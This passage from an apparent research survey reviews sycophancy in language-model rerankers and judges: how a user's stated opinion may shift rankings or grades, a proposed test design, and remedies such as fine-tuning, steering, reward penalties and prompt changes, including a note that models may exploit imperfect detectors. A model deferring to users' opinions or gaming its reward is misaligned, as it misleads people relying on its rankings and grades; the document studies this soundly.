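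Zhuang and colleagues suggest that tuned models focus more on the instruction and less on the document, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation, which also doesn't involve sycophancy, is that tuning changes which words a model predicts will come next, so a model trained to write helpful replies may become worse at predicting what people type into a search box.

A general assistant could also be useless as a reranker. *RankVicuna* (2023) reports that Vicuna, an early open chatbot, failed completely at listwise reranking, often returning the passages in the order it received them. To do the task, it needed training on rankings produced by GPT-3.5. A test of sycophancy has to rule out this failure, because a model that always returns the same list would appear unaffected by any opinion.

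Newer assistants are much better at ranking, but specialised training still helps. Dinzinger and colleagues compared released Qwen chat models with versions trained on relevance labels (rerankers), using ten collections. At the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, the chat model scored 26.6 and the reranker 56.1, while keyword search scored 43.2. At 8 billion parameters the chat model scored 51.1 and the reranker 59.4, and at 27 billion they scored 56.4 and 59.6. The models they call "untuned" had already been trained as assistants, so these results don't show how assistant training affects ranking.

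Qwen3-Reranker is trained from the pretrained checkpoint instead of the chat model, so it learns to judge relevance without first being trained as an assistant. If assistant training causes a bias towards the user, rerankers built this way might avoid it. They could still inherit any tendency the base model has to follow claims in the prompt, and nobody has checked whether training on relevance labels removes it.

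### Requests for one side and beliefs about the answer

Many rerankers receive only a query and some documents. A user's opinion can reach them through the wording of the query or, in a chat assistant, through earlier messages.

If the query is "evidence that coffee is harmful", a study finding that coffee is harmless should have a lower unbiased value u, because the user asked for the other side. If the query is "is coffee harmful?" and the user said earlier that they think it is, studies on both sides answer the question. Their values of u shouldn't depend on the user's belief, so a reranker that moves the agreeing study up has a bias, d. The documents and the new order could be identical in both cases.

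Queries such as "why is coffee bad for you?" fall in between. They ask for reasons behind a claim that may be false, so a document correcting the claim could be the most useful result. How high it should rank depends on what the search engine is for, and people would have to decide on that position before anyone could call a ranking biased.

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) shows how much a slanted query can change search results. For each of 500 claims, a model wrote an imaginary document with a favourable, critical or neutral slant, and the system used that document as its search query. The overlap between result sets ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, measured as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets were equal in size, any two shared roughly 60–70% of their documents. For one claim that the paper follows through each stage, the different evidence still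 led to similar verdicts. The slant was in the query, so the search system was working as it should when it found text that resembled its input.

The same problem affects studies of answers. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, had three assistants with web search answer about 15 questions in a row on each of 1,180 contentious topics. Some questions supported the original premise and others challenged or reversed it. GPT-4o-mini changed its stance about nine times per conversation and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice, as scored by a model judge. Ratnakar and Raghavendra attribute these changes to deference to the question's framing.

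But a favourable reply about coffee's benefits and a critical reply to the next question, about its risks, can both be accurate. The assistants contradicted themselves only if the two replies couldn't both be true. The study also didn't measure the order of the search results, so it can't show whether a biased ranking contributed.

### A test that would settle the question

The test needs neutral queries, such as "is coffee harmful?", and pairs of documents that answer them equally well but reach opposite conclusions. Each pair should match in length, style and use of the query's words. People should confirm that the two documents are equally relevant, because model judges are a poor substitute here. Balog and colleagues found that model judges favour rankings made by language models, and Meng and colleagues found that a reranker used as a judge rates its own rankings highest.

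The user's belief should then change while the query stays the same. In one version of the prompt the user says "I think coffee is harmful", and in the other "I don't think coffee is harmful". The search-agent study risked mistaking copied words for agreement. That risk is smaller here because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

For a pointwise reranker, two measurements are enough to isolate the bias. Let the gap be the log-odds of the document that says coffee is harmful minus the log-odds of the one that says it isn't. A belief that coffee is harmful adds d to the gap, and the opposite belief subtracts it, so

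d = (gap when the user thinks coffee is harmful − gap when the user doesn't) / 2

If the gap is 1.1 with the first belief and −0.3 with the second, d is 0.7. The average of the two gaps, 0.4, is the model's preference for the first document regardless of the user's belief, perhaps because that document is better written. Mentioning any opinion may make the model say "yes" more often, but this tilt, b, cancels within each gap.

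A positive d would show that the opinion affects the ranking, but not that the model is deferring to the user. The researchers should therefore add Atwell and colleagues' third-person control and subtract its d from the d for the user's opinion. Another version should mention both conclusions without endorsing either, since naming an answer was enough to influence models in the chat experiments.

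The researchers should also report what happens to full lists that mix the matched pairs with better, worse and irrelevant documents. A d of 0.7 would reverse many close pairs, but it couldn't lift an irrelevant document over a good one that scores 3 higher. It would be useful to count how many pairs change places and how many agreeing documents enter the top ten. nDCG would be a poor measure by itself, because it doesn't change when two equally relevant documents swap places.

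Listwise rerankers need an extra control because their rankings depend on the order of the input. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small models 25 films or books in 20 different orders. The average rank correlation between the resulting lists was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that 15–21% of pairs changed places when only the input order changed. A researcher who tests a single input order could easily mistake some of this change for the effect of an opinion.

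Accurate rerankers can also be unstable. One of the corrections Bito and colleagues tried was the best at getting a relevant item into the top five, but its rankings barely correlated from one shuffle to the next (below 0.13). To test for sycophancy, researchers would have to run every opinion with the same set of shuffled orders and look for changes beyond those that shuffling produces.

Researchers could find out whether instruction tuning is responsible by running the whole test on the checkpoints saved after each stage of training Tülu 3 or OLMo. Each checkpoint would get the same prompt, including a few worked examples, balanced between "yes" and "no", so that the base model can follow the format. If the user's d rose at the instruction-tuning stage by more than the third person's, that would be the first direct evidence that this training makes rerankers sycophantic. If only b rose,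 tuning would have made the model more lenient. If the base model already had the same d, instruction tuning could not be its source.

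## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tested most sycophancy remedies on chat assistants and most leniency remedies on judges. No published trial appears to have tested whether any remedy stops a reranker from favouring documents that agree with the user. If a judge is equally lenient towards everyone, researchers can correct its pass rate arithmetically after grading, but if its scores follow the user's opinion, they have to change the model or keep the opinion out of the prompt.

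### Changing the model

An early remedy addressed the worry that instruction tuning doesn't teach models to distinguish opinions from instructions. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues converted labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced an invented linguistics professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The training answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the professor.

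Wei and colleagues first asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion, and discarded those it got wrong. To a model that doesn't know which claims are true, the right answer seems to match the professor's view at random, so the model may learn to answer at random. After this training, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected absurd sums almost every time, even when a professor of mathematics endorsed them, though the training examples had contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every wrong sum. It had probably been guessing at many of the claims, so discarding the claims it got wrong would still have left those it guessed correctly.

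On Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, the trained models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10% less often. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put the improvement at about 20% on the questions about language processing, with none on philosophy or politics. Averaged over the three sets, that is about 7%, within Wei and colleagues' range. The models may therefore have learnt mainly to ignore opinions about language tasks, the subject of their training examples. Their success with the sums suggests that they also learnt something broader about checkable claims.

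Fine-tuning a whole model can damage its other abilities. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by training only the parts most involved in backing down. They used Llama 2 and Mistral assistants, which nearly always apologised when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They tested each attention head, a component that moves information between words in the prompt, by replacing its output with the output it gave when the user agreed with the answer. If the model then became less likely to begin with "Apologies", that head had contributed to the apology. Only about 4% of heads had a noteworthy effect. They then trained the most influential heads on conversations in which the assistant keeps its right answers and corrects its wrong ones.

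The table shows the results, in percent, for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. LoRA is a standard method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| What the researchers trained | Right answers kept when challenged | School mathematics | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original assistant) | 18.9 | 33.9 | 64.2 |
| The whole model | 84.1 | 25.3 | 60.9 |
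| Selected heads only | 86.7 | 35.5 | 65.3 |
| LoRA weights | 79.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |

Training the whole model did the most damage in Mistral 7B, whose score on the reasoning questions fell from 65.8% to 8.2%. But training with LoRA protected Llama's other abilities as well as training only the selected heads did, and training 64 random heads still raised the share of right answers kept to about 74%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training examples, and less from finding the right heads.

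The training carried over poorly to opinion questions, where agreement with the user fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. One reason may be that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" affect the model through different heads, so training against one kind of pressure could leave the other almost unchanged. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, later found that a few early heads carry the user's stated opinion, however it is phrased, and that disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy while leaving factual accuracy largely intact. The heads involved in "Are you sure?" suppress the model's original answer. A requester's opinion usually reaches a judge as a stated claim, so the early heads are the more promising target there, but no one appears to have tried disabling them in a judge. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) offers another way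 to choose what to fine-tune, using a second network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features.

Steering alters a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Nguyen and colleagues identified the five words or word pieces in each prompt that contributed most to a sycophantic answer. They measured how the model's internal state changed when they blanked these out, and used the average change to steer the model. In the best case, the share of answers that followed the fictional experts fell from 96% to 25%, and it fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. However, the experts were always wrong, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored better.

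Developers can also change what training rewards. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal state, to score how sycophantic a reply is. They then subtracted a multiple of that score:

new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

To test this, Papadatos and Freedman had an assistant write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, for a user who liked or disliked the poem, and kept the comment with the highest reward. With more comments to choose from, the ordinary reward selected comments that followed the user's opinion more closely, while the new reward selected ones that followed it less. This is one of the few trials in which the model assesses writing, but they measured only the comments' tone and left the question of whether quality fell to future research.

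Shapira and colleagues later derived the smallest penalty that stops preference optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It applies only to replies that endorse a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀))

Here M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing replies, M₀ is the same average over corrections, and β is the optimisation strength. In the earlier example, every agreeing reply scored 0.41 more than every correction, so λ is 0.41 for any β. Subtracting λ from the reward for agreeing replies returns the model to its original 20% rate of agreement without changing its preferences among corrections. If corrections already have the higher average, the penalty is zero.

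Shapira and colleagues support their penalty with a proof, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty would only hold agreement at the level the model had before preference optimisation, so any sycophancy from instruction tuning would remain. It also requires knowing which users are wrong and detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief through framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

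Filtering the preference data looks less promising, since Blank and colleagues had to remove a large part of the dataset to reduce OLMo 3's sycophancy.

### Changing the prompt

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is cheap but unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how strongly six models' answers depended on a hint from the user:

S = log₁₀(share giving the answer when the user hints at it / share giving it when the user hints against it)

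A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 0.3 means the model gives an answer twice as often when the user hints at it.

In one of the three tasks, the model judged which of two answers to a question was better. Average scores ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3. A judge with a score of 0.25 might choose answer A 64% of the time when the requester leans towards it and 36% when the requester leans against it. These results are direct evidence that a requester's hint can sway a judge. But commands had the strongest effect, and a model may reasonably treat a command as an instruction. The experiment also lacked a third-person control.

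Bhalla and Gligorić tested remedies only on contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites. An instruction that began "Do not be sycophantic" reduced sycophancy in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. It worked least well when the user sounded most certain. Instructions to search agents had similarly uneven effects in Xiao and Yu's experiments.

The other remedy gave the model ten worked examples and had it reason in five steps, one of which was to consider what it would answer if the user had hinted the opposite. Most models' scores fell close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.6's score under the most confident hints fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Without the remedy, the models had to answer in a single word, so the improvement may come partly from the worked examples or the chance to reason, and not just from considering the opposite hint.

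A more reliable approach is to withhold the requester's view, since a judge can't follow an opinion that isn't in its prompt. The nearest trial concerns assistants that store notes from a user's past conversations. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of handling these notes with four small open models. Deleting every note produced the least sycophancy, but Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy was then 13.5%, compared with 44.0% when another model decided which notes to keep, reword or delete. Some of the tasks needed the notes, for example to personalise an answer. A judge seldom needs the requester's opinion to grade an essay, so withholding it should reduce accuracy much less.

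When a note contradicted the evidence, rewording it worked much less well than deleting it. The reworded notes began with warnings such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". Sycophancy on these questions stayed at 80% or above in three of the four models with the reworded notes, whereas deleting the notes lowered it to between 0% and 44% across the models. Deleting the requester's opinion from a grading prompt would probably work better than labeling it as an opinion. But the opinion can't be deleted when it is part of the material the judge must grade, such as a conversation in which one reply agrees with the user.

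Judging in a fresh session removes an earlier argument with the user from the model's context, but it does not remove the user's opinion if the new prompt repeats it. Kim and Khashabi's comparison of conversation and judging comes closest to testing this remedy, and the models were only slightly more accurate as judges than in conversation.

A judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had the judge write a rubric once per question and use it for every pair. In relative terms, contradictions between verdicts when the two answers swapped places fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Such contradictions are common. When all the answers came from one capable model, even Gemini 2.5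 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on a quarter of pairs.

The SAGE test suite measures consistency, so a judge that ranked answers exactly as the requester wished could get a perfect score. Rubrics might still reduce sycophancy if the judge wrote them before seeing the requester's opinion, since otherwise it might choose criteria that suit the answer the requester likes.

Telling a judge to be strict, as a remedy for leniency, can make its grades less accurate. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded each student, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. With a neutral prompt, the models' average errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points. The strict prompt described a harsh teaching assistant who awards the minimum defensible score, and added,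 "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this prompt, 14 of the 17 models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

Calling the assistant harsh had little effect without the two marking rules, changing the average error by less than two points in each of three models. The ban on partial credit, which contradicted a marking scheme that gave points for parts of a task, was enough by itself to make two of those models give nearly everyone zero. Leading commercial models were less affected but also became less accurate. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

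On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, the same strict prompt made ten of the models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had marked this exam too generously under the neutral prompt, so the strict prompt offset some of their leniency. A strict prompt helps only if its severity roughly matches the judge's leniency on that exam, and checking this requires human grades.

Training on those human grades can also make the judge more accurate. Habibullah and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams. On students held back from training, the models' average errors fell from 4.06–7.99 points to about 2 or less on the first exam. On the second, which had a scale of about 65 points, they fell from 4.66–12.30 to about 3.4. After training, the strict prompt and two other harsh prompts changed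 the error by at most 0.32 points. A lenient prompt changed it by at most 0.39, except in Qwen3-Coder-30B, where it changed by up to 1.81. The models became much less sensitive to instructions about severity, but the trial doesn't show whether they would be swayed by a teacher who says "I think this student is excellent".

### Correcting the scores

Some remedies leave judges lenient and adjust their verdicts afterwards. Pooling several judges helps a little. Feng and colleagues found that a panel's combined verdicts were up to 15% more consistent than those of its best member, but debates between copies of one model usually made verdicts less consistent.

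In the audit of feedback on student programs, Jain and colleagues used a majority vote of 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error for the six models with human labels was 14.8 percentage points, or 4.8 after the researchers recovered many missing verdicts. Lenient judges seldom reject feedback, so a few rejections are more informative than many approvals. The researchers then tried a minority veto, counting feedback as invalid if at least four judges rejected it, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

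The veto still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. When 92.5% of feedback is valid, these errors nearly cancel, and the estimated valid share is 93.5%. If only 70% were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of nearly 88%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to choose four as the threshold, and another task might need a different one.

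Their other method estimates the leniency of the judges and the quality of the models together. It uses the audit formula for the share of outputs a judge accepts, treating each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) as unknowns. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. A regression finds values that reproduce the observed shares and stay close to the human labels. Without any labels, the error was 15.8 points, because a high acceptance rate can result from good feedback or lenient judges. With labels for five models, the error on the remaining one was 1.2 points.

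Labelling all the feedback from five models takes a long time, about 200 hours by Jain and colleagues' estimate for the five they added to an existing dataset. The 1.2 also isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, because it is the average of six errors, each measured on the one model left for testing, whereas 2.8 is the worst of six. The models were also much alike, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid, so simply guessing that each was as good as the average of the other five would have been wrong by about 2.3 points on average. The method needs a test on models that differ more.

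With a single judge, one can rearrange the audit formula to find p, the true share of valid outputs, from a, the share that the judge accepts:

p = (a + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 accepts 89.7% of outputs, p is 0.147 / 0.21, or 0.70. The small denominator magnifies any error in the rates. The table shows the formula's estimates for this judge and a balanced one when the true share is 70% but the measured TNR is wrong.

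| Mistake in the TNR | Lenient judge (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) | Balanced judge (TPR 0.91, TNR 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points too low | 43% | 66% |
| 5 points too low | 61% | 68% |
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 5 points too high | 76% | 72% |
| 10 points too high | 80% | 73% |

The correction is therefore least reliable for the judges that need it most. Measuring the lenient judge's TNR to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 invalid outputs. If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, about 3,800 randomly sampled outputs must be labelled to find that many. If a judge accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often, the correction's denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

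The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same after calibration, but sycophancy would change them. If a judge is more lenient when requesters praise their own work, a TNR measured with neutral prompts will be too high for those requesters, and so will the corrected pass rate.

### Changing how rerankers score documents

Two reranking methods change what the model has to produce. Their designers wanted better rankings and were not trying to reduce sycophancy.

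In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang and colleagues gave a model graded relevance labels instead of a yes-or-no choice, and tested the rankings on eight collections. The yes-or-no prompt had an average nDCG@10 of 47.7. Replacing the words with "Relevant" and "Not Relevant" gave 47.9, three graded labels gave 49.9, and a scale from 0 to 4 gave 50.2. Dropping the word "yes" made almost no difference, which is expected if a habit of saying "yes" raises every document's score equally. The middle grades helped separate documents that a two-label prompt had scored close to 1. These gains depend on ranking documents using the probability of each label. When the researchers ranked them by the label the model wrote, ties reduced the three-label score to 39.9.

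Later results suggest that graded labels have limits. Yu and colleagues found that small models overrated more passages on a four-point scale than with two labels, so a prompt that improves ranking can still produce worse labels. Dinzinger and colleagues got a larger gain by training on relevance labels, although they used other collections. Graded labels also don't obviously protect against the influence of a user's opinion, which could shift probability from "Somewhat Relevant" to "Highly Relevant" as easily as from "No" to "Yes".

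The other method ranks documents by the model's attention instead of asking it for a verdict. Attention weights determine how much each word in a prompt draws on the words before it. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, put the documents first and the query last, then added up the attention from the query's words to each document. They repeated this with "N/A" as the query and subtracted the result, which removes the attention a document receives whatever the query is.

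With Llama 3.1 8B, the attention method had an average nDCG@10 of 49.1 over 11 collections, compared with 48.6 for a listwise prompt, and it cut the running time by more than 60%. The differences were much larger on some collections. The attention method scored 84.5 against 66.7 on a collection for checking claims, but 51.9 against 63.9 on the 2020 TREC queries. Mistral 7B gained more on average (46.6 against 40.1), partly because with the listwise prompt it produced a correctly formatted list only 34.3% of the time.

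A reranker that gives no verdict could still favour documents that support the user's opinion, even though it can't be biased towards answering "yes". An opinion in the query may increase the model's attention to documents that share its words, and subtracting the "N/A" result wouldn't remove this effect. Subtracting the attention produced by the opinion alone might remove some of it, but this is untested.

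### Overcorrection

A remedy can also make a model disagree with users who are right. Trials that test only wrong opinions, such as Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments, can't detect this. According to Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, Buchan found in 2026 that a steering direction meant to counter sycophancy can also suppress agreement with true statements. Removing the agreement direction from reward models had a similar side effect in Fein and colleagues' experiments.

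Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues also steered their models away from sycophancy. With the selective filter on stored notes in place, mild steering lowered Llama's sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They didn't compare it with steering in a random direction or check whether the models still agreed with true claims, so even a real reduction might have come from the models disagreeing more in general.

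Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to answer against the user's hints on the debate questions in *SWAY*. Under the most confident hints, it scored −0.35 without any remedy and −0.37 with the five reasoning steps. A score of −0.37 means it said "yes" less than half as often when the user hinted at "yes" as when the user hinted at "no". The user's opinion still influences such a model, and someone who noticed this could get the answer they wanted by arguing against it. A judge with the same bias would give an essay a lower score because the requester liked it.

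Training examples can guard against overcorrection by including users who are right. The professor in Wei and colleagues' examples was sometimes right, and Chen, Huang and colleagues trained assistants to correct wrong answers as well as keep right ones. Their Llama model's accuracy was 47.0% before the challenge and 47.6% after it, so it gained about as many right answers as it lost, which is reasonable because the challenge contained no information.

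Trials on judges should include cases where the judge ought to change its verdict. Bhalla and Gligorić report that models using their reasoning steps still responded to genuine evidence. Researchers could compare a judge's response to "I think this proof is wrong" with its response to the same sentence followed by the number of the faulty line. A good remedy would remove the effect of the bare opinion but keep the effect of pointing out a real error.
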